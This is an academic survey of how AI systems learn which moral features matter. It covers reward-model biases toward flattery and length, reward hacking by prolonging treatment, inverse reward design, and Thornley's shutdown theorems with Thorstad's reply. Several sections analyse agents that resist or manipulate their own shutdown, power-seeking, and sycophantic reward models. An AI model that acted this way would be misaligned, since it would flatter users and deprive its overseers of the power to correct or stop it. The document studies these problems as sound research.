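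The table determines how far a judgement about one action carries over to another. In a simple case that Wynn and colleagues work out, the learner knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions. Both have similarity c to a new action and similarity b to each other, and each has similarity 1 to itself. The predicted score is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + b)

Suppose the learner knows that two lies each score −1, where 0 is neutral, and b = 0.2. If a misleading silence has similarity 0.6 to each lie, its predicted score is 0.6 × (−2) / 1.2 = −1, so the learner treats it as just as bad as either lie. Halving the similarity to 0.3 halves the predicted score to −0.5.

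Wynn and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how closely each language model's table matched the human one. Programs with more human-like tables earned higher morality scores and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the 25 new actions. The pattern held for most of the ten values they tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where a closer match didn't significantly help programs make predictions about new actions, perhaps because an action's difficulty depends on who is doing it. Human similarity ratings were also a poor guide to an arbitrary target, the number of characters in each description.

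A correlation across language models doesn't show whether human-like similarities caused the better learning, because better models may resemble people more and also be more useful in other ways. Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's table of similarities towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. Only the similarities changed, so this result supports a causal claim.

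This result doesn't show why people's similarity ratings help. The actions were all morally loaded, and people may have rated two of them as similar partly because both seemed wrong. In that case, the ratings already contained some information about the morality scores that the program was supposed to learn. The paper's simulations compute the "human" similarities entirely from those scores. They show that good similarities help and that bad enough ones are worse than none, but they don't show that people's similarity ratings are good.

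A high correlation can also hide serious errors about a few pairs. Suppose a model ranks the 1,225 pairs by similarity exactly as people do, except that it ranks the ten least similar pairs as the most similar. Its ranking still has a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking. If each of those ten pairs consists of an honest act and a deceptive one, the learner will extend approval of the honest acts to the deceptive ones.

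We also learn little about current chatbots from this result. When Wynn and colleagues let nine language models choose actions directly, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice. The correlation between human-like similarity and reward fell to 0.1 because the models had little room to improve.

### Features that ethicists and the public choose

Other researchers have asked people directly which features are ethically relevant. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program called GenEth that develops a moral principle in conversation with ethicists. An ethicist describes a dilemma by listing the features of each possible action, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and rating the strength of each with a whole number. The ethicist also says which action is right. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a method for finding logical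 rules that fit examples, to look for a principle that gives the right answer in every case so far.

Contradictory judgements can reveal a missing feature, as in Dietrich and List's test for an incomplete list. If two cases have the same score on every feature but the ethicists favour honesty in one and a comforting lie in the other, they must either use a finer scale or add a feature, such as whether the patient asked not to hear bad news. GenEth can detect the contradiction, but the ethicists have to identify what is missing. The Andersons also rely on cases in which ethicists agree, which leaves out much of what a value learner would need to ask about.

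Allocating donated kidneys is a harder test because ordinary people disagree about it. Rachel Freedman and colleagues first asked members of the public which characteristics of patients should count. They chose three from the answers: age, drinking habits and other health problems. With two levels of each, there are eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs to compare. The researchers estimated a score for each kind from people's choices and used the scores to break ties between matchings that would give kidneys to the same number of patients.

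Asking people which features matter is an unusual first step, since most studies of moral preferences start with the researchers' own list. But people can name the same feature for different reasons. Someone who ranks a heavy drinker lower for a transplant may think that the operation is less likely to succeed, or that he is to blame for his illness. Both reasons favor the same patient, but if a doctor reports that the drinking won't affect the operation, only the second still counts against the drinker.

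In a study published in 2025, Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about their reasons for such choices. The participants gave the same characteristics different weights and used different methods to decide, including shortcuts. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their decisions. A model with one fixed list of features and one set of weights would treat all of this as noise. But if someone changes her mind because the interview made her notice a feature she had overlooked, her later answer is better evidence than the average of the two.

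### Outcomes nobody has demonstrated

No set of questions will cover everything a powerful system might bring about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* proposes to fill the gaps by inferring some of a person's values from their other values. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even though we have never seen him react to one, because we assume he values his health and know that scorpions can harm him.

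The paper represents this with a formula. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), which it has for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with respect to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't, both calculated from the person's own beliefs. Suppose the patient values recovery after honest advice at 1 and illness at 0.2, and believes that surgery raises her chance of recovery from 40 to 90 per cent. If surgery has no intrinsic value for her, its value is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.4. If a new drug offers the same chance of recovery, the learner can infer that she would value it equally.

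This helps a learner decide which features matter because it separates what matters in itself from what matters as a means. A learner that knew r(surgery) = 0 could leave surgery out of its description of outcomes once it had recorded recovery and any other effects she cared about. But the method has to start with some intrinsic values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't infer these from choices alone.

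The paper also leaves open how a learner should handle false beliefs. If the assistant falsely convinces the patient that surgery always works, the formula's value for surgery rises from 0.4 to 0.48. A learner that serves her current values would then recommend surgery more strongly because of the false claim, while one that serves the values she would have with true beliefs needs a rule for when to overrule her.

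In a 2025 workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes building a separate small system for each set of situations in which the same things matter. Hiring a philosophy professor and hiring a factory manager would need different systems, because different qualities make someone good at each job. In Dietrich and List's terms, Chang groups contexts that have the same set of relevant properties, N(K). Each system would use evaluative information, such as an expert's judgement that an answer was misleading, rather than a measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints.

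This avoids applying one list of features to every situation, but people have to draw the boundaries before the learning starts. Chang expects specialists in a field, with help from philosophers, to find most of them fairly easily. That seems plausible for jobs but less so for medical advice, since the two doctors described earlier gave the same verdicts yet disagreed about whether what matters varies from patient to patient.

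Chang also thinks that learners use too few ways of comparing options. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* explains that most AI systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang adds a fourth relation, being on a par, for options such as two very different careers. If the careers were equal, a slightly higher salary in one would make it better, but often it doesn't. So a learner shouldn't give two outcomes the same value merely because a person can't rank them. If it did that with the two careers, it would have to conclude that the slightly higher salary settles the choice. Chang would have the system pass such cases to people.

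### Does similarity track moral relevance?

SIRL and the study of fifty actions both assume that people judge things to be similar when they match in the respects that matter. We can test this on three histories in which the patient recovers. In A, she has surgery after honest advice. In B, she has the same surgery after misleading advice. In C, she gets honest advice and recovers without surgery. On the utilities used earlier, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 0.8, so A is morally more similar to C than to B. But many people would probably pair A with B, because those histories differ only in a sentence or two of advice.

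SIRL's loss would then push A and B closer together than A and C. The network could still record the deception as a small difference, and a later reward could give that difference a large weight. But the network could also give A and B identical features, because this answer doesn't penalise that, and then no reward built on those features could distinguish A from B.

Replacing C with a copy of A that happens on a Wednesday would prevent this. People who care about deception should then pair the two honest histories and leave out B. This question works because it compares one difference with another while everything else stays fixed. A random question is unlikely to do that, since only 16 of the 560 possible sets of three histories compare the weekday with deception in this way. With twenty yes/no features, the proportion falls to about one in 180 billion. Someone therefore has to choose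 the useful questions, which requires her to suspect already that deception matters.

How similar two things seem may depend on what else they are compared with. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky asked people which country was most similar to Austria. They most often chose Sweden when the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when Norway replaced Poland. No fixed set of distances fits both answers, since Sweden would have to be both closer to Austria than Hungary is and further away. The change of options seems to have changed which features people noticed. Similarly, people might notice deception in a set of histories where it varies a lot and overlook it in a set where the treatments vary more.

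Designers could ask people which two histories are most alike morally. People should then pair A with C more often, but the question loses the main advantage of similarity questions, which is that people can answer them without first deciding what they value. The answers would be moral judgements, and an assistant could change them by persuading a patient not to mind being misled.

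## Errors in learned relevance, and acting when unsure

A learner can ignore a difference that matters morally, or count one that doesn't, whichever method it uses to find out what people care about. Theorists have worked out how much harm an ignored difference can do, and experimenters have measured how strongly language models respond to differences they should ignore. A learner also has to decide how to act while it is unsure which differences matter.

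### What an ignored attribute can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that works for a person whose utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Each attribute uses up a limited resource, so once the resource runs out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot's objective, called a proxy, rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy as high as possible.

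If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If any of them were higher, the robot could still lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster. The main theorem says that it will be under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
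- At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

Optimising the proxy will then eventually lower the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided the neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation. If the first condition fails, there is at least one proxy for which the result is not guaranteed.

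As a small example, let h and t be the changes in a patient's health and in the assistant's honesty from today's levels, and suppose that h + t can't exceed 0. Let her utility be (1 − 2⁻ʰ) + (1 − 2⁻ᵗ). Each extra unit of either attribute then adds half as much utility as the one before, and each unit lost removes twice as much as the one before. The assistant's proxy includes only health.

| Health (h) | Honesty (t) | Her utility |
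|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −6.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −30.0 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,022.0 |

The proxy improves in every row. If honesty couldn't fall below −3, the damage would stop at −6.1. If her utility were 2h + t, trading honesty for health would always help her. The theorem therefore covers attributes that become more valuable as they become scarcer, which seems true of honesty and of most other things people care about.

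In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, so utility is 14.1. If the site began with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, optimisation would reduce utility from 18 to 14.1. The loss is limited because extreme values, whether positive or negative, use up the limit of 100.

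Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, so that a suitable proxy can rise only when utility does. But the robot must then avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy to cover whatever she currently values most per unit of resource. In the third row of the table, one more unit of honesty would raise her utility by 4 and one less unit of health would lower it by 0.125, so she should switch the proxy to honesty. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and doesn't interfere with her updates.

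### How an invariance test works

An invariance test applies the one-difference test to a model. Researchers change only something the model should ignore and check whether its output changes. *DynaCF* (2026) gives a simple version for reward models. The margin m is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected answer to the same question. The tester rewrites the preferred answer in a way that shouldn't matter, such as by removing its bullet points, and calculates the new margin m′. The tester then records the size of the change, |m − m′|, and whether m′ has fallen below zero, which would mean the model now scores the rejected answer higher.

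Suppose a model scores an honest answer 2.0 and a misleading one 1.5. Without its bullet points, the honest answer scores 1.2. The margin falls by 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3. The change in formatting has made the model score the misleading answer higher.

A model that gave every answer the same score would pass every invariance test, so a good test also needs pairs whose difference should change the score. Missing tests can also look like passes. For example, *DynaCF* sets a pair's sensitivity to zero when no valid rewrite is available.

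### Length, style and agreement

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the results without the exaggeration. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair.

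Across the five features, the tested models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 per cent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. Chatbots acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

The reward models also favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. By this standard, a preference for lists is an error only when people don't share it. The standard is less convincing for moral features. If most people preferred comforting lies, a reward model that agreed with them would count as correct.

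Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of the data, when only one of two answers contained a list, human annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. A reward model can learn this preference and apply it where a list adds nothing.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar problems in five reward models, most of them among the best openly available at the time. An older model was biased towards long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite one and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

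To test agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred answers that agreed with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried to remove these biases from inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations over examples with a feature, subtracted the average for examples without it, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. This reduced the effects of length and hedging, and average accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 70 per cent. It didn't work for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused some other loss. A user's opinion is sometimes evidence about the answer, so the score should sometimes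 depend on it.

Written principles do not guarantee the right weights either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours. A language model produced the preference labels by following written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, but the fitted reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Its designers could correct this by forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviours, but only because sycophancy was already on their list. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) narrows the search for the source of such a weight to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects her, because only these comparisons can shift reward from one kind of answer to the other.

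Even a small reward for an irrelevant difference can do great harm if the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this for agents that are rewarded for a means as if it were an end. Suppose an assistant that treats patients earns 100 for each recovery but must then wait 1,000 steps for its next patient, so it averages about 0.1 per step. If its reward function also gives 5 for every step a patient spends in treatment, it can earn 5 per step by never ending the treatment. A learner that separates too many outcomes is easier to correct than one that merges them, as explained in the first section, but it can still do harm before it is corrected.

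### Training on pairs that differ in one attribute

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried the obvious way to correct a reward model, which is to train it on the same kind of pairs that expose its errors. Adding pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled as worse reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use pairs of answers to teach a reward model which differences matter and which don't. Their system, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, so the better answer in each pair is known. To teach which differences don't matter, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither addresses that question, so Crome labels the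 pair a tie.

Let Δ be the difference between the two scores, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). For a pair with a winner, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as the winner's lead grows. For a tie, it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on tied answers is lowest when their scores are equal. It is 0.69 when the score difference Δ is 0 and 1.13 when Δ is 2, so training pushes tied answers towards the same score.

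On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two answers, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8 per cent with Crome, 82.5 per cent with an earlier method of adding training pairs, and 81.2 per cent with ordinary training. The gain over the earlier method was largest on safety questions, from 74.7 to 87.1 per cent. But Crome did worse than the earlier method in some categories. On difficult chat questions, for example, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.7 per cent with Crome and 64.8 per cent with the earlier method.

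Srivastava and colleagues also ran an invariance test with 23 kinds of change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. Crome beat the earlier method on 21 of them, but its accuracy still fell by about 20 per cent compared with the unaltered questions, while the earlier method's accuracy fell by 21.5 per cent.

Crome has the advantage of not needing a list of irrelevant features, of which there may be thousands, but it does need a list of relevant ones. If the language model leaves honesty off that list, no pair will isolate it. The ties could make this worse. When Crome attaches two answers about surgery to a question about cooking, it may label them a tie even if one is misleading. That is reasonable if an answer's quality depends entirely on the question, but an off-topic falsehood can still be dangerous.

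Removing one irrelevant feature can also make a model rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. As they increased the penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, which are words or parts of words. But the model's stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models already score it lower, so the penalty strengthened an existing incentive to sound sure.

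Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a real correction from such a substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The difference may appear only in the new answers that a model produces after training on the corrected reward. Testers therefore need to examine those answers and measure features other than the one the correction targeted. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success.

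The same difference may matter for one question and not for another. A patient's sex is relevant when she asks about a drug's effects in pregnancy, but not when she asks how to appeal against a hospital bill. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, following a policy they developed with experts.

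The researchers trained a model to give equally good answers to both prompts only where the difference shouldn't matter. Comparing the reward scores directly would have been misleading, because the reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described someone white or male. So they reworded one answer to fit the other prompt and scored both answers under that prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning had widened the gaps in answer quality between groups. The new method narrowed them without lowering overall quality, and the model still adapted its answers when race or gender was relevant. However, the method relied heavily on labels marking where the difference mattered, which a value learner would have to work out for itself.

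### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that rewording a question could also reverse a language model's moral advice, because most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Their human participants didn't show this bias. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the bias came from training them as chatbots.

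We can separate such a bias from a model's moral view by asking a question in two opposite forms. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time when we ask whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, and 10 per cent of the time when we ask whether the doctor should hide it. Its answers then favour telling the truth 30 per cent of the time under the first wording and 90 per cent under the second. If the bias towards "no" is equally strong both times, the model would favour telling the truth 60 per cent of the time without it. The first wording lowers that figure by 30 points and the second raises it by 30. A value learner that used only the first wording would conclude that the model opposes telling the patient.

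### What training leaves open

A learner can make these errors even if every training label is correct. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit that training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these, each with equal probability. In their model, the rewards of situations that never came up in training can be anything, so training doesn't determine which differences between those situations matter.

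They apply this to an agent that can shut down or continue in a situation unlike any in training. Some reward functions make shutting down the best choice. Swapping the shutdown reward in such a function with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a new function that fits the training just as well. The new function makes continuing the best choice, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If there are n such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing. At least n/(n + 1) of the functions therefore favour continuing, which is 90 per cent when n = 9. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about later rewards, and that it can't get back to any situation it met in training.

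In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which is mainly about whether AI systems would resist shutdown requests, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all reward functions that fit an agent's training are equally likely. He imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake, the first she has ever seen. She could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Her experience has taught her that theft is wrong, so the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that she will walk away. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, however, the chance that an artificial agent would walk away could be no higher than one half, and would fall with each further option. Thorstad replies that current models learn features such as "snake" and "theft" and apply them to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either.

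This is a good objection to assuming equal likelihood, one of the simplifications Krakovna and Kramar say they would like to see relaxed. But it doesn't show that a model will learn the right features. The CoinRun agent consistently generalised from the wrong feature, the end of the level, and the reward models described above generalised from length and confidence. Training makes some generalisations much more likely than others, but it can still leave open which of two features matters if they always occurred together, as deception and rule-breaking did in the earlier hospital example.

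### Keeping several groupings in play

A learner in this position can give a probability to each grouping of outcomes that fits its evidence and take all of them into account when it acts, rather than commit to one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. In this method, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind.

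Suppose the designer wants a robot to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She writes a reward function that penalises grass, and it works well in training. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalise it. The robot considers many possible sets of true weights w for the features of a route, and updates their probabilities by

P(w | her reward function) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

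Here φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature on the routes that her function produces in training, and β measures how good the robot assumes she is at writing reward functions. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give every possible route a high score. There is no lava in training, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, including in Z(w). Her reward function therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot stays as unsure about lava as before.

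The learner also has to use that uncertainty when it acts. A robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average of the possible weights, so if the weights that make lava good cancel out those that make it bad, it will drive through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample some weights from the distribution and choose the route with the best worst case. They measure each reward relative to a reference point, such as the starting position, because the choice of zero would otherwise affect which option looks safest.

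In simulations, this robot mostly avoided lava, while one that took the designer's function literally often drove into it. The method helped even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and could label it as target, so much of the information that set lava apart was lost before the robot began to reason about rewards.

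Later work changed both the evidence and the way the robot uses it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines these functions into one distribution. An environment with lava would then provide evidence about lava. However, the method plans by maximising expected reward, which disregards the remaining uncertainty, as the paper acknowledges. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines further questions with cautious planning.

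### When to act, decline or ask

Suppose an assistant can take an action that is certain to gain a patient 5 units of utility. The action also differs from inaction in a way the assistant has been ignoring, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this difference matters and carries a loss of 100. If the assistant follows the most likely grouping, it will ignore the difference and act. But the expected value of acting is 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, and the value of declining is 0, so it should decline. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance that the difference matters is below 5 per cent.

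If the assistant can ask the patient first and her answer is always right, it will act in the 90 per cent of cases where the difference doesn't matter and decline in the rest. The expected value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so asking is worth up to 4.5 units of her time and patience. The table compares four policies, assuming that asking takes 1 unit.

| Policy | 10% chance that the difference matters | 1% chance |
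|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely grouping | −5 | 4 |
| Maximise expected value without asking | 0 | 4 |
| Choose the best worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask first | 3.5 | 3.95 |

At 10 per cent, asking is clearly best. At 1 per cent, asking is worth only 0.95, slightly less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant should act without asking. The cautious policy declines in both cases, and would still decline at one in a million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that the robot would do better to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

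Real actions differ from inaction in countless ways, so both caution and asking questions have large drawbacks. Suppose an action has a hundred ignored differences, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. None alone would be a reason to decline, but together they have an expected loss of 10, twice the gain from acting. Asking about all of them would itself cause a loss of 100. The assistant could describe the whole plan and ask for approval once, but the patient would then have to notice the one difference that mattered.

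A question is more valuable when its answer applies to other cases. If one answer settles 50 similar decisions, it is worth up to 225 instead of 4.5, provided the learner is right that the decisions are similar.

Declining can also do harm. If the patient's condition would worsen by 8 while the assistant did nothing, acting would be better than declining, with an expected value of −5 rather than −8. A perfect answer would raise the expected value from −5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.7, so asking would add 8.7, provided she could answer in time.

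Her answers may also be wrong. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, asking the question in the original case is worth 3.1, and if they are right less than about 68 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing. These figures assume that the assistant doesn't influence her mistakes. If the assistant has already persuaded her not to mind the difference, she will say the difference doesn't matter even when it does. An assistant that trusted her answer would then act every time and lose an average of 5.

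## Indifference to manipulation in the shutdown theorems

Asking people for corrections works only if the agent leaves them free to correct it, and the simplest correction is to switch the agent off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that any agent meeting six conditions will interfere with its own off switch whenever it cares whether someone presses it. One of the six is a rule about which histories the agent must rank equally, and the proof depends on it.

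### Three acts and one button

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He considers an agent that can try to prevent the press (Prevent), leave the button alone (Leave), or try to cause the press (Cause). If it chooses Leave, it expects a press with probability g. Prevent lowers this probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. The agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and carries on otherwise. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens once the button is or isn't pressed.

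Each act therefore gives a lottery over complete histories. U is the lottery the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P is the lottery it expects if the button is pressed. A history includes the agent's own acts, so U after Prevent differs slightly from U after Leave.

Thornley's condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation requires the agent to be indifferent between histories that differ only in which of the three acts it chose. In Broome's terms, interfering with the button is not a justifier, though the agent may still care a great deal about whether anyone presses it.

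The other five conditions are more familiar:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. (This would rule nothing out if outcomes could include their alternatives, as Herb's shares did.)
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to work out what each present act leads to.
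- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between things the agent is indifferent between leaves it indifferent.
- Transitivity: the condition that Maurice's holiday preferences violated, here applied to indifference as well.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

The First Theorem is that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

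To prove the first half, start with the lotteries. By Backward Induction, Prevent is worth fP + (1 − f)U and Leave is worth gP + (1 − g)U, where P and U carry a record of the act. Now compare U after Prevent with U after Leave. Their histories match one for one except for the act, so the manipulation condition makes the agent indifferent between each matching pair, and therefore between the two lotteries. The same goes for P. This is the only step that uses the manipulation condition directly, and it lets us ignore the record of the act from here on. Since f is smaller than g, Prevent gives a better chance of U, and by Better Chances and Transitivity the agent prefers it to Leave. The comparison with Cause works the same way, and swapping U and P gives the second half. ∎

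Suppose carrying on is worth 1 and shutdown 0, and the chance of a press is 10 per cent after Prevent, 50 per cent after Leave and 90 per cent after Cause. The three acts are then worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the agent also counts interference as a loss of d, Prevent is worth 0.9 − d. Any positive d breaks the condition, so the theorem no longer applies, but the agent will still choose Prevent if d is below 0.4. If carrying on is worth 100 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 40.

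### Why the agent would care about the button

The First Theorem would be harmless if agents rarely cared whether they were shut down. Thornley's Second Theorem implies that this is unlikely for agents with complete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

His example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. When two runs are the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. The six possible short runs and six possible long runs form 36 pairs. If the agent has complete and transitive preferences, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because each short run can tie with at most one long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one.

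Thornley's Third Theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes interfere with the shutdown button even though doing so takes time and energy. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step, and sees no value in merely staying switched on. It will then also give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from gaining the 101. An agent that refused all such trades would be too short-sighted to be much use.

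### Training the agent to dislike manipulation

The obvious way to avoid the theorems' conclusion is to reject the manipulation condition and train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this can give us much assurance, because we couldn't confirm that the dislike was general or strong enough.

Designers might punish an agent in training whenever it blocks the shutdown button, until it reliably stops. The agent may then have learned a general dislike of manipulation, or only separate dislikes of the particular acts they punished. Either would explain its behaviour in training, and Thornley argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to say which it has learned.

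In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) thinks the narrower lesson is a real possibility because the concept is complicated. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user isn't, though both make the user less likely to press the button. To tell them apart, an assistant needs the distinction between misleading a patient and helping her, which is what a value learner is trying to learn in the first place.

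The numbers above illustrate the problem of strength. A dislike of interference worth 10 will stop the agent from interfering as long as it never stands to gain more than 10. If every opportunity in training was worth less than 10, the designers have no evidence about what the agent will do when an opportunity is worth 40.

### A request to stop

Thorstad replies that nobody has asked Thornley's agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk, but would rather drop it once he tells it to. He therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to stop.

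A shutdown request may change what the agent believes. Suppose carrying on is worth 1 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, while shutdown is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, carrying on is worth about 0.9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 1 per cent, carrying on is worth about −9, and the agent now prefers to shut down. This is compatible with all six conditions, and the First Theorem then predicts that the agent will try to cause the button to be pressed. Thornley would count that as a failure, because people should control the button. Thorstad drops this requirement, since he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

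Thorstad also argues that the histories themselves now differ in respect for human preferences, because the agent obeys a request in one and evades the same request in another. An agent that cares about those preferences will not be indifferent between the two histories, so it violates the manipulation condition without any special training about buttons.

Adding the request doesn't break the condition by itself. Thornley's histories include everything that has happened, so they can contain a request, and here both do. The request adds a relational property in Dietrich and List's sense, "against someone's wishes", which an act has or lacks depending on what came before it. A model that left the request out couldn't represent this property. But an agent that gives the property no weight will still be indifferent, and one that gives it a little weight may still choose Prevent, as it did when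 d was below 0.4.

### What would decide the dispute

Thorstad's reply works only if agents care about human preferences, at least when people state them emphatically. The argument from beliefs works only if they also share some of our view of what counts as a catastrophe. If people asked an agent that values only paperclips to stop, it would learn that they were alarmed, but this would give it no reason to expect that carrying on would produce fewer paperclips.

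Thornley's argument works only if there is a serious risk that we will build capable agents that don't respect our wishes enough. He argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad answers that agents that sometimes fail to do what we want are very different from agents so unconcerned with us that they would cause an existential catastrophe after a clear warning. He adds that designers would need to train a special dislike of manipulation only if their agents were already that unconcerned.

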